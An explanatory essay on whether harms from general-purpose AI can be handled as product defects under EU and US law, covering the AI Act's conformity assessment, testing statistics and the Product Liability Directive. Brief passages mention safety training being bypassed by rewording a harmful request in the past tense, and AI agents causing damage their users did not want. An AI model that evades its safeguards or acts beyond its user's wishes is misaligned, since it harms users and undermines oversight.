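# Which harms from general-purpose AI resist treatment as product defects

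## Product law and general-purpose AI: the background

Product law is the body of rules on the safety of goods. Before a product goes on sale, its manufacturer must show that it meets legal safety requirements, a procedure the EU calls conformity assessment. If a defect in the product later causes an injury, the manufacturer must pay compensation, a duty called product liability. Legislators and judges developed both sets of rules with physical goods in mind, such as cars, drugs and kettles. General-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are software that can draft a contract, debug a program or give advice on a divorce. It is an open question how far rules made for physical goods can govern them.

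### Checks before sale

One example is a phone charger, which converts mains electricity to a low, harmless voltage. In the EU it falls under the Low Voltage Directive, which covers equipment rated between 50 and 1,000 volts of alternating current, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's online legal database. The directive aims to ensure that people can use such equipment safely for its intended purposes. The manufacturer has to assess the charger's safety, compile a technical file showing that it complies, sign a declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on the product.

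The legal requirements are broad, and the engineering detail is in voluntary technical standards. According to FPS Economy, Belgium's economy ministry, a manufacturer who designs and builds to a "harmonised" standard gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements that standard covers. Manufacturers who don't follow the standard have to prove compliance another way.

The CE mark is the manufacturer's own statement. No central EU body grants it, according to the European Union's *CE marking* page. For many goods, the manufacturer carries out the whole assessment alone. For riskier ones, typically medical devices or machinery, the law may require testing by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do this work. The mark refers only to the moment the product went on the market, so the declaration may no longer hold if somebody alters the product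 later.

Dangerous chargers still reach buyers. Safety Gate's *Alert number SR/01668/26* (2026) describes one that France reported to Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for unsafe products. Its mains and low-voltage circuits were too close together, so a user could touch live parts and get a shock. The importer withdrew it from the market. A 2020 European Commission notice describes the same fault in another charger, which breached the standard EN 62368-1. The retailer recalled that charger from buyers. In *Product Safety Information Notice on Certain Chargers on SHEIN marketplace (II)* (2025), Ireland's consumer authority, the CCPC, announced a recall of four chargers from the online marketplace SHEIN. They had poor insulation, faulty earthing and no proper protection against overheating. Irish customers had bought 81 of them, and SHEIN had contacted every buyer.

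Checks before sale are far from perfect, but they are workable because engineers know in advance what to look for, can measure it, and can identify the buyers once they find it.

The AI Act, the EU's law on AI, adopts this procedure for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. An amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for those systems (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

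### Compensation after injury

Product liability took its modern shape in the United States. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) describes its history as a series of responses to new technology. In the 19th century, an injured person could generally sue only a seller with whom they had a contract. The arrival of the car led courts to drop that rule. In *MacPherson v. Buick*, early in the 20th century, Judge Benjamin Cardozo's court allowed people hurt by a defective vehicle to sue a manufacturer with which they had no contract for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care.

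Negligence is hard to prove against a manufacturer. If a charger shocks its owner, she can win a negligence claim only by showing that the manufacturer did something careless, such as skipping a test, and the evidence for that is in the manufacturer's own files. By the middle of the twentieth century, American judges had begun to accept strict liability instead, and in 1965 the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential but non-binding summary of the law, adopted it. Under strict liability, the owner has to prove that the charger was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts reasoned that a manufacturer can test its goods and track their failures far better than a customer can, and that it can spread the cost of accidents through insurance or slightly higher prices.

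Even under strict liability, the claimant must show a defect. American law recognises defects of manufacture, of design and of warning. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own blueprint, such as a hairline crack that makes a bottle explode. A design defect is a danger in the blueprint itself. Sharkey explains that the courts drifted back towards negligence in design cases. Most of them now weigh the risks of a design against its usefulness. The *Restatement (Third)* of 1998 went further and required the claimant to point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the product's risks and kept its benefits, but that test has not spread widely.

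The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces one from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and its single definition of a defect is a lack of the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Checks before sale and compensation after injury support each other. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent her kind of injury. The owner of a charger with its circuits too close together could therefore use the regulator's rule to win her case. Lawsuits can also inform regulators, and Sharkey gives the example of medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews clinical trials before it approves a drug, but some dangers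 appear only once a much larger and more varied population takes it. Lawsuits reveal those dangers and give the manufacturer a reason to keep looking for them, and the FDA can then tighten its requirements.

Product law is easy to apply to a charger because it has one purpose and fails in ways that engineers have catalogued. If it burns someone's hand, the injured person and the injury are identifiable, and a wider gap between two circuits would have prevented the burn.

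### How general-purpose AI differs

The definitions here come mostly from the AI Act, as amended in July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 3*). A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. An AI system is what people use, and it combines a model with an interface and other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

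The provider is the company that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as an insurer whose staff write letters with ChatGPT. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes at home is not a deployer. If a firm builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model and sells it under its own brand, the firm is the chatbot's provider and the model is a component from a supplier.

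Older AI raised fewer difficulties because most of it was task-specific. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) describe how such systems are developed in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. To build a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay, for example, developers gather past cases with known outcomes, hold some back, train the model to reproduce the outcomes of the rest, and test it on the cases they held back. A credit model is somewhat like a charger in that the test measures how well it does its intended task, covers the situations in which a bank will use it, and gives the same figure when another evaluator repeats it.

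A general-purpose language model, by contrast, is first trained to predict missing or upcoming words in enormous quantities of text. In the process it forms internal representations that are useful for many tasks, including ones nobody trained it for, so there is no single task to test it on. Evaluators measure broad capabilities such as reasoning, usually with sets of questions, but Wang and colleagues consider the connection between those scores and performance in actual use often tenuous. The same model may sort job applications, tell children bedtime stories and write code for a hospital, and each use can go wrong in different ways.

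A general-purpose model's behaviour is also learned rather than specified. An investigator can compare a finished charger with its circuit diagram. A model's developers choose its training data and methods, but they do not write down what it will answer. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that safety training can fail in unexpected ways. In one set of experiments, putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round it.

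Makers also differ in how much control they keep over a product after the sale. The maker of an ordinary charger loses control of it once it leaves the warehouse, whereas the provider of a chatbot typically runs it on servers the provider controls, sees how people use it and changes it while they do. EU law calls this "manufacturer's control", which under the Product Liability Directive includes the mere ability to supply software updates. A provider with such control can repair a fault after release, and so has less excuse for leaving it alone. Developers have much less control over open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters, then copy and modify them out of the developer's reach.

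Lastly, more firms shape the final product. A charger may pass unchanged through an importer, a distributor and a shop. An AI model may pass from its developer to a company that trains it further on specialised data, then to one that builds it into an application, then to a deployer, and each may change how it behaves. Wang and colleagues think this strains the American rule on component parts, under which a supplier is liable mainly if its own component was defective or if it took a substantial part in fitting the component into the final product. The rule assumes that a court can still distinguish the component from the rest of the product, which may be impossible after further training. They add that courts have been reluctant to blame the makers of general-purpose tools for what others do with them. Even so, they do not conclude that developers should escape responsibility, given how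 much control developers keep.

Sharkey is more optimistic about existing law. She cites a US Supreme Court case in which manufacturers that sold turbines without asbestos could still be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. On her reading, a developer that has reason to know what others will add to its model may be in a similar position.

### Six questions for any harm

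Whether product liability can deal with a given harm depends on six questions. Most follow the structure of the Product Liability Directive, and the charger passes all six.

1. Is there a product on the market? The directive covers movable goods, electricity and software that someone supplies in the course of business, even free of charge. A charger in a shop obviously qualifies.
2. Is the loss of a recognised kind? Death and personal injury count, including medically recognised psychological harm, as does damage to property or data, with exceptions mainly for professional use. A burnt hand is on the list, and so is a scorched carpet at home.
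3. Is there a defect? People are entitled to expect that they can hold a charger without touching live parts.
4. Did the defect cause the loss? The claimant has to prove it, but once she has established the defect, the court presumes the link if the damage is of a kind that typically goes with it. Electric shock and bad insulation are about as typical a pair as one could find.
5. Is there a person who can claim? The right belongs to a natural person who has suffered the damage, though someone else may bring the claim on their behalf.
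6. Would a changed design remove the harm without removing the function? A charger with better insulation still charges a phone. The directive does not make this a condition of liability. It comes from the American idea of a reasonable alternative design, and it matters because, where no such design exists, a court can award money but the next customer faces the same danger.

### Three kinds of harm

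AI can also injure people in ways that look much like a charger's. The difficult candidates lie elsewhere.

Emergent misuse is harmful use of a general-purpose model that its provider neither designed it for nor specifically foresaw. For example, a criminal might use a coding assistant to break into a company's network. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses in which AI companies report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. The assistant is working properly in the sense that the intruder exploits the same skill that honest programmers pay for. A related harm occurs when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps with little supervision, does damage that neither its provider nor its user wanted.

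Gradual loss of personal autonomy is a slow weakening of someone's ability to form their own beliefs and make informed choices. For example, a person might let a chatbot plan, write and decide for them for years until they manage badly without it, though no single conversation caused the harm. The evidence is limited. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI, and few studies have followed users for long.

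Diffuse harm is large in total but so thinly spread, or so mixed up with other causes, that no one person can show that it caused them a loss. If a popular chatbot gives slightly wrong answers about public affairs, or tends to tell users what they already believe, millions of people may end up a little worse informed, but hardly any of them could say how this had harmed them.

Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether existing liability law can deal adequately with the harms of general-purpose AI. AI companies are subject to tort, contract and criminal law like anyone else, and some experts cited in their survey of the science expect liability to be central to protecting victims. But harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, and harder still because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread over model developers,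 application builders, deployers and users, and agents that act with less human oversight add to the uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations and do not test their view against the rules of any one legal system. They add that companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

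## What conformity assessment can and cannot certify

The AI Act takes a high-risk AI system through much the same steps as a phone charger. The provider works out what the system is for, checks it against the legal requirements, signs a declaration and adds a CE mark. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has the full wording. No provider has to follow the procedure yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. But the text is detailed enough to show how it would apply to both a recruitment tool that only ranks applications for warehouse jobs and a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, which will also rank job applications if somebody pastes them in.

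### From purpose to risk class

The procedure starts from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies for its system in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose, so nobody can assess performance under the Act until the provider has said what the system is for. Providers must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

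A provider can state the recruitment tool's purpose in one sentence, but an honest provider of the assistant would have to say that it is for whatever the user wants, within some limits.

The next step is classification under Article 6, which has two routes into the high-risk class. One is for regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product has to go through an outside assessment. Under the July 2026 amendments, software that only adds convenience or assists the user no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

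The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Employment includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the recruitment tool is on the list. Systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do only a narrow procedural task, are exempt unless they profile people. A program that converts CVs into a common format might therefore be exempt, but one that scores applicants on their personal histories would not be.

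Annex III omits many ordinary uses of the assistant, including marriage advice, companionship and help with writing code. The Commission can add uses, but only within the annex's eight areas. So a person could rely on a chatbot for years, or an intruder could use a coding assistant to break into a network, without either use triggering an assessment.

### A purpose that covers everything

The assistant can rank applicants, which is a use on the high-risk list, but the assistant counts as high-risk only if that use is part of its intended purpose.

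Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers providers that present a system as useful in many contexts and do not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses. The Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. For instance, a company that forbids hiring decisions in its terms could not rely on that exclusion if it advertised the assistant with a film of a manager drawing up a shortlist.

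The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission was due to issue them on 2 February 2026, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, but published only a draft, on 19 May. Businesses then had until 23 July to propose changes (Osborne Clarke, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026). Secure Privacy, a compliance-software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. None seems to have appeared by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which covers the Commission's work on the Act to 24 November, mentions none.

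If the final version keeps paragraph 12, providers will have two ways to respond, and both are awkward.

A provider can keep advertising an assistant for any task and accept that it is high-risk. The provider would then have to show that the assistant is fit for marking exams, assessing creditworthiness and sorting emergency calls, because a language model can do all of these and Annex III lists them. If the assistant can process a user's voice, somebody might also use it to infer emotions, which is a biometric use and can require an outside assessor. These requirements would apply even though people mostly use the assistant for other things. The draft guidelines describe the scope of the high-risk class as "limited and proportionate", which would not be true if it included every popular chatbot.

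The provider can instead exclude every high-risk use, clearly and in all its materials, and the same software then falls outside the class. Paragraph 12 concerns how the provider describes the system and does not require the assistant to refuse when a user pastes in forty CVs. Two assistants with identical abilities could therefore end up in different classes because their providers describe them differently.

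The Commission's approach has some merit. Manufacturers of ordinary goods also define what their products are for, and the rule at least stops a provider from profiting from a use it claims to forbid. Providers may not be able to avoid the rule by dividing a task among several agents, because the draft, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, covers interconnected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

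When a provider excludes a use, Article 25 passes responsibility for that use on to others. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer who uses an assistant to reject job applicants, against its provider's instructions, has arguably done this and would then have to carry out a conformity assessment.

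The employer is in no position to carry out a conformity assessment, because it doesn't know how the developer trained the model and has none of the test records. Normally the original provider must help by supplying documentation, information about known weaknesses and technical access. But that duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. Such an exclusion therefore keeps the original provider out of the high-risk class and also leaves the employer without the documents it needs. The Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25 that may soften this result, though they cannot change the article itself.

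### The requirements

A high-risk system has to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Most of them refer to the system's intended purpose, and they are much easier to apply to the recruitment tool than to the assistant.

| Requirement | Recruitment tool | General-purpose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | The provider can list the main risks, such as rejecting good candidates or disadvantaging women | The risks vary with the use, and users keep finding new uses |
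| Data (Article 10) | Past applications for similar jobs | Enormous quantities of text, representative of no particular task |
| Documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12) | One task and the tests for it | Training and broad tests, but not every use |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Error rates, broken down by group where appropriate | No single accuracy figure means much |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | A recruiter who can overrule the ranking | Often only the user, who may have asked because they could not judge the matter themselves |
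| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Resistance to tricks such as hidden text in a CV | Resistance to anything that a user or a web page might put in front of it |

Article 9 also limits the provider's duty to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. This limit resembles the question of whether a changed design would remove the harm without removing the function. If people come to depend on an assistant simply because it is good at planning and writing, its provider could argue that no reasonable design change would prevent that, and that the risk is therefore outside its duty. The argument might fail, since a provider can at least warn users or design the assistant to teach as well as answer, but Article 9 does not settle the point.

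### How much a clean test record proves

Before release, providers must test a high-risk system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The Act gives no figures for these.

Suppose a system fails in some dangerous way with probability *p* each time someone uses it. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

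(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when *n* tests produce no failures, and statisticians call it the rule of three.

Now suppose the assistant passes 30,000 tests without a failure. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. At a billion exchanges a day, a round number for a very popular service, that allows up to 100,000 dangerous failures every day. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the provider would need about three billion tests without a failure.

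The same result would be reassuring for the recruitment tool. If employers use it on 50,000 applications a year, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means at most five such failures, and a recruiter has a chance to catch them.

The calculation is also too favorable to the assistant, because it assumes that the tests are independent and a random sample of real use, and neither assumption is likely to be true.

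The tests may not be independent, because evaluators often produce a large test set by rewording a smaller one. If the 30,000 tests are 300 situations in 100 wordings each, and the system always passes or fails all the wordings of a situation together, there are only 300 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises to 1 in 100, or up to ten million failures a day.

The difference between tests and real use is a worse problem, because extra tests of the same kind don't help. Suppose that one exchange in a thousand is of a type the evaluators never thought of, such as a very long conversation with somebody in a mental health crisis, and that the assistant fails in a tenth of those. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, which at a billion exchanges a day is again 100,000 failures a day. Yet it could pass any number of tests drawn from the other 99.9% of exchanges.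 Attackers make the problem worse still because they can search for the one wording that works, as in Bengio and colleagues' example of the harmful request in the past tense, and a random sample is unlikely to include that wording.

Evaluators also have to recognise a failure when it happens. A dangerous dose in a medical answer is easy to mark as wrong. But a slight bias across thousands of answers about politics may look acceptable in each one, so an evaluator who marks them one at a time could pass them all.

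Tests find faults that the provider can then fix, and a system that fails them should not be on sale. But passing them is evidence only about the situations tested, and for a general-purpose assistant those cover a small part of what its users will do.

### Standards that have not arrived

Under the AI Act, as with chargers, a provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, but most of the standards are still in development. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026.

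That first standard concerns quality management, or how a company organises its work. A provider can follow it by writing sound procedures for testing, record-keeping and complaints. This is as easy for an assistant as for a recruitment tool, but nobody can learn from the procedures how often the assistant gives dangerous advice.

The delay also helped postpone the law itself. The high-risk rules were to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its preamble cites late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, which together threatened to make compliance much more expensive. IAPP reports that industry also pressed for delay, with more than 110 EU-based businesses among those who lobbied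 for a two-year pause.

The Commission originally proposed that the rules start only once the standards were ready. According to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026), the final text sets fixed dates instead, so the rules will begin whether or not the standards are finished. If they are not, the Commission may issue "common specifications", substitute technical rules that also give a presumption of conformity. Without either, providers of most high-risk systems will have to judge their own compliance against the Act's general wording.

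It is unclear how much the standards will help with general-purpose systems once they arrive. A standard for recruitment software could name the groups to compare and the error rates to report, but a standard for an assistant would have to choose which of its many uses to test, a problem providers already face.

### Who checks, and what the mark covers

Most of the high-risk systems in Annex III will never go to an outside assessor. For every Annex III area except biometrics, the Act prescribes internal control under Annex VI, in which the provider checks its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation against the requirements. The recruitment tool takes this route, as would an assistant that counts as high-risk because employers use it to screen applicants.

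The rules for biometric systems are stricter. Their provider can choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must use the Annex VII procedure, in which a notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation. AI in regulated products is assessed under the procedure that already exists for the product.

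The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other areas of Annex III, but it must consider whether notified bodies have the capacity. If the same company or corporate group makes both the assistant and the model inside it, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, generally supervises the assistant. The Commission is responsible for any outside assessment such a system needs before release.

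An outside assessor would improve the assessment in some respects, because it has less reason than the provider to overlook a bad result and can refuse a certificate. But like the provider, it can't test uses nobody has thought of, and it has to judge the system against a purpose the provider wrote.

After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity on its own responsibility and keeps it available to the authorities for ten years. It also adds the CE mark, digitally if the system is available only online. For most Annex III uses, it registers the system in an EU database.

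On the recruitment tool, the mark means that the provider has declared the tool compliant for ranking applicants. On an assistant, it would mean compliance only for the high-risk purposes the provider had assessed, and would give no assurance about the assistant's advice on medication. Buyers may read too much into the mark, because they would see the same chat window and the same mark whatever they used the assistant for.

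### Changes after release

The declaration of conformity has to identify a particular system. That is simple for a charger with a model number, but the provider of an online assistant can replace the AI model inside it overnight.

The Act deals with this partly through monitoring. Providers must collect and review experience from the use of their systems so they can correct faults, and must report serious incidents. The Omnibus dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

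An assistant's provider is in some ways well placed to monitor it, since the provider can search its records for dangerous answers, subject to privacy law. But those records cover only the conversations. They may show that a user asked how to reset a bank password, but not whose account it was. They can also show that somebody consults the assistant forty times a day, but not whether that person is becoming more or less capable.

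The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose the system was assessed for. Changes that the provider settled and documented in advance don't count. The distinction is workable for the recruitment tool. Retraining it each year on new warehouse applications, within error limits fixed beforehand, could be a planned change, while using it to select nurses would be a new purpose.

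Conformity assessment is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because its provider may swap the underlying model, rewrite its standing instructions or give it access to email and a web browser. Any of these changes can alter its behaviour in thousands of uses, and the provider has to decide which ones affect compliance. If it treats every change as substantial, it will have to assess the system continuously and delay repairs as well as new features, but if it treats none as substantial, the declaration of conformity will soon no longer match the system in use. Even a notified body's certificate, which can last up to four years for an Annex III system, depends on the provider to recognise when a change is substantial.

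The risk can also change while the software stays the same, for example when users discover a phrasing that gets round a safety measure or start to rely on a chatbot for a task its developers never considered. Monitoring may detect this, and Article 9 requires the provider to feed the results back into its risk management. But such changes in use do not trigger the rule on substantial modification, which applies only when somebody changes the system or its purpose.

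Conformity assessment also misses some older types of system. A provider that lawfully put a type of high-risk system on the market before the relevant cut-off date can generally go on supplying it without an assessment until the provider significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool that nobody updates might therefore stay exempt for years, while an online assistant that changes every few weeks would probably lose the exemption soon.

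### General-purpose models have no conformity assessment

All of these steps apply to AI systems. The Act prescribes no conformity assessment for the general-purpose model inside a system, however capable the model is. It places separate duties on the model's provider, which are heavier for models that present systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

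Some critics think even these duties are a mistake. The legal scholar Martin Ebers, among others, argues that parts of the Act, including its rules on general-purpose models, depart from its own risk-based approach. On this view, risk comes from use. The same model may write birthday cards for one customer and triage patients for another, and a legislator who regulates the model has to act before knowing how it will be used. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, but a model trained with fewer could do more harm in the wrong setting.

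The objection is stronger against the threshold, though the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no such risk, and the Commission can revise the figure. The wider objection is less convincing because the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which doesn't require anyone to know the exact use in advance. A model may be capable of helping an amateur attack a power grid, but no provider will list that as an intended purpose, so sorting systems by purpose would miss the danger. A flaw in a model can also spread to every product built on it, and the firms that build those products may be unable to detect the flaw, let alone repair it.

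According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities. Regulating models this way departs from a purely use-based scheme, but it is defensible because a model has capabilities before anyone gives it a purpose. However, it leaves model providers without an equivalent of the CE mark. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It directs providers to a code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

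### Assessing one use at a time

Conformity assessment works best when a system has a fixed use, such as sorting CVs for recruitment, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as an example of a high-risk use. The provider of CV-sorting software knows who will use it, what they will feed into it and what decision will follow. To test the software, the provider can gather several thousand past applications, have experienced recruiters mark which candidates were qualified, and count how often the software rejects a qualified person.

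Conformity assessment can also compare error rates between groups. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 8% of qualified men and 14% of qualified women. The provider can look for the cause, perhaps a penalty for gaps in employment, then correct it and run the test again. The amended Act allows providers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose where it is strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. A check before sale can therefore catch a harm that would be hard to address through lawsuits, since a rejected applicant sees only her own decision and could hardly discover the pattern alone.

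The test result is only as reliable as the recruiters' judgments of past applications against which the tool is scored. If those recruiters shared a prejudice, the tool may reproduce it and still score well. The provider also carries out the assessment itself, because recruitment tools go through internal control. However, a regulator can ask for the documentation, find the test and dispute it.

The same method works when the tool contains a general-purpose model. A firm might build its CV-ranking product on another company's model, restrict the model to that task and test the finished product on warehouse applications. It would have to show only that the product ranks these applications acceptably, not that the model is safe for every use. Article 25 requires the firm to have a written agreement with the model's supplier covering the information and technical access it needs. If the supplier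 replaces the model with a newer version, the firm will have to check whether its test results still hold.

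## Which AI offerings and which losses product liability covers

Some dangers will get past any check before sale, and product liability determines who pays for the resulting injuries. Before a court considers whether a chatbot was defective, the injured person has to show that it was a product and that she suffered a kind of loss the law compensates. Most chatbots will probably count as products in the EU, while American courts are still divided. The limits on which losses qualify exclude far more claims than the requirement that the chatbot be a product.

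### Software as a product in the EU

The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product, but Article 4 of the European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly includes it. The new directive's recitals, which help courts interpret its articles, give AI systems as an example. They also say that software counts whether it is stored on the customer's device or runs in the cloud, so a provider can't escape liability by keeping a chatbot on its own servers.

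The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a small language model for anyone to copy and adapt is therefore not liable under it. If a toy company builds that model into a talking doll, the company may be liable for defects in the model, but the student still isn't. The exemption doesn't apply when the supplier charges for the software, or takes users' personal data for anything beyond improving its security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that gives away a model's parameters to win customers for its paid services is probably acting commercially too, though the directive doesn't mention that case.

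Information is not a product either. The directive's recitals give e-books and media files as examples, and in its 2021 *Krone* ruling the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. A chatbot's answers are information in the everyday sense, so the exclusion, read literally, would put most of what chatbots do outside the directive.

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes a narrower reading. The institute is an independent law-reform body, and its views don't bind any court. The institute distinguishes information that software displays from information that it generates. Suppose a woman with a skin disease finds a recipe for a horseradish poultice on a social network. The person who posted it typed eight hours instead of eight minutes, and she follows it and suffers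 serious skin irritation. Under this reading, product liability doesn't apply because the network only displayed the mistake, as a newspaper might have done. If the network's own AI composes the recipe from several sources and gets the time wrong, the injury comes from the way the software works, and the network is liable as the manufacturer of a defective system.

The institute takes the same view of a system that shows her the one faulty recipe among many correct ones because it learned in training to prefer the longest treatment. An assistant that searches the web may display and generate information in the same answer. If it quotes a faulty page word for word, its provider could invoke *Krone*, but if it summarises the page, the same wrong number is arguably its own output.

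### Product or service

The exclusion of services is the hardest to apply, because the directive does cover "software as a service" (programs that customers use over the internet). It gives no test for telling the two apart.

The European Law Institute suggests that the answer depends on who is using the software. It compares someone driving her own car with a passenger in a taxi. Both depend on the vehicle, but the taxi company uses it and sells the passenger a journey. To identify the user of a piece of software, the institute proposes four questions:

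1. Who decides to use this software for the task, rather than some other means?
2. Who decides when, how often and in what circumstances it runs?
3. Who enters the prompts, commands or other data?
4. Who is mainly responsible for checking the output?

Someone who asks a chatbot to find a restaurant is its user, because she chooses the chatbot, decides when to ask and judges the suggestions herself. In that case, the chatbot is a product. If she instead visits a restaurant-rating site that runs a chatbot in the background, the site is the user and she receives a service. The institute considers a companion chatbot, which people use for company and advice, a clear case of a product.

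The same software can be a product in a claim against one defendant and part of a service in a claim against another. If a hospital's AI system misses a tumour, the system is a product in a claim against its developer. But the hospital's interpretation of the result is a service, so a patient suing the hospital would normally need a basis other than product liability, such as negligence.

The four questions are harder to answer for AI agents. A user may go to bed after telling an agent to sort out her insurance. The agent decides when to run each step, writes its own prompts and checks its own work. She chose the software, but neither she nor the provider does these other tasks. A court could still reasonably call the agent a product, since she started it and the provider supplied it for that purpose, but the comparison with a driver would no longer help much.

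Even if the offering is a service, the provider may be liable for software it built to deliver that service. In *Veedfald* (2001), one hospital made a defective fluid for a procedure at another hospital under the same authority. The Court of Justice held that product liability could cover the fluid even though nobody had sold it. By analogy, a social network that writes its own software for choosing posts could be liable as the software's manufacturer if the software shows a user only negative posts and she becomes severely depressed. The institute admits that the court might not extend *Veedfald* to software so closely integrated with a service.

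The institute also suggests that an online service could count as a component of the app people use to reach it. The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, as a navigation system needs live traffic data. The institute wonders, though, whether applying this to a whole social network would be far-fetched. The Court of Justice has yet to rule on any of these questions.

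### Which products the old rules still govern

Whether the new or the old directive applies depends on when the product was placed on the market or put into service. Placing a product on the market means first supplying it commercially in the EU. Putting it into service means first using it commercially when it has not already been placed on the market, as when a bank starts using a credit-scoring model it built for itself.

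Under Article 21 of the directive, the 1985 rules still govern products put on the market before 9 December 2026, including chatbots already available in the EU. Someone injured by one of these chatbots in 2028 may have to persuade a court that software was a product under the 1985 rules, without the new directive's rules that make a case easier to prove.

It is less clear how long an online chatbot remains the same product when its provider changes it every few weeks. The directive's recitals describe a substantially modified product as essentially new, so a substantial change restarts the ten-year limit on claims, while ordinary updates do not. Unless product-safety law sets a different threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. If a provider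 puts a much more powerful model into its 2025 chatbot in 2027, a claimant could argue that the new rules apply from then on. The directive does not expressly extend this test to the changeover between old and new rules, so the courts will have to decide.

### Products in American law

American product liability is mostly state law, and its definitions date from a time when products were physical objects. The *Restatement (Third)* defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". It also covers other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way. Courts no longer automatically exclude software from the definition, according to the European Law Institute, but they have not settled on a rule.

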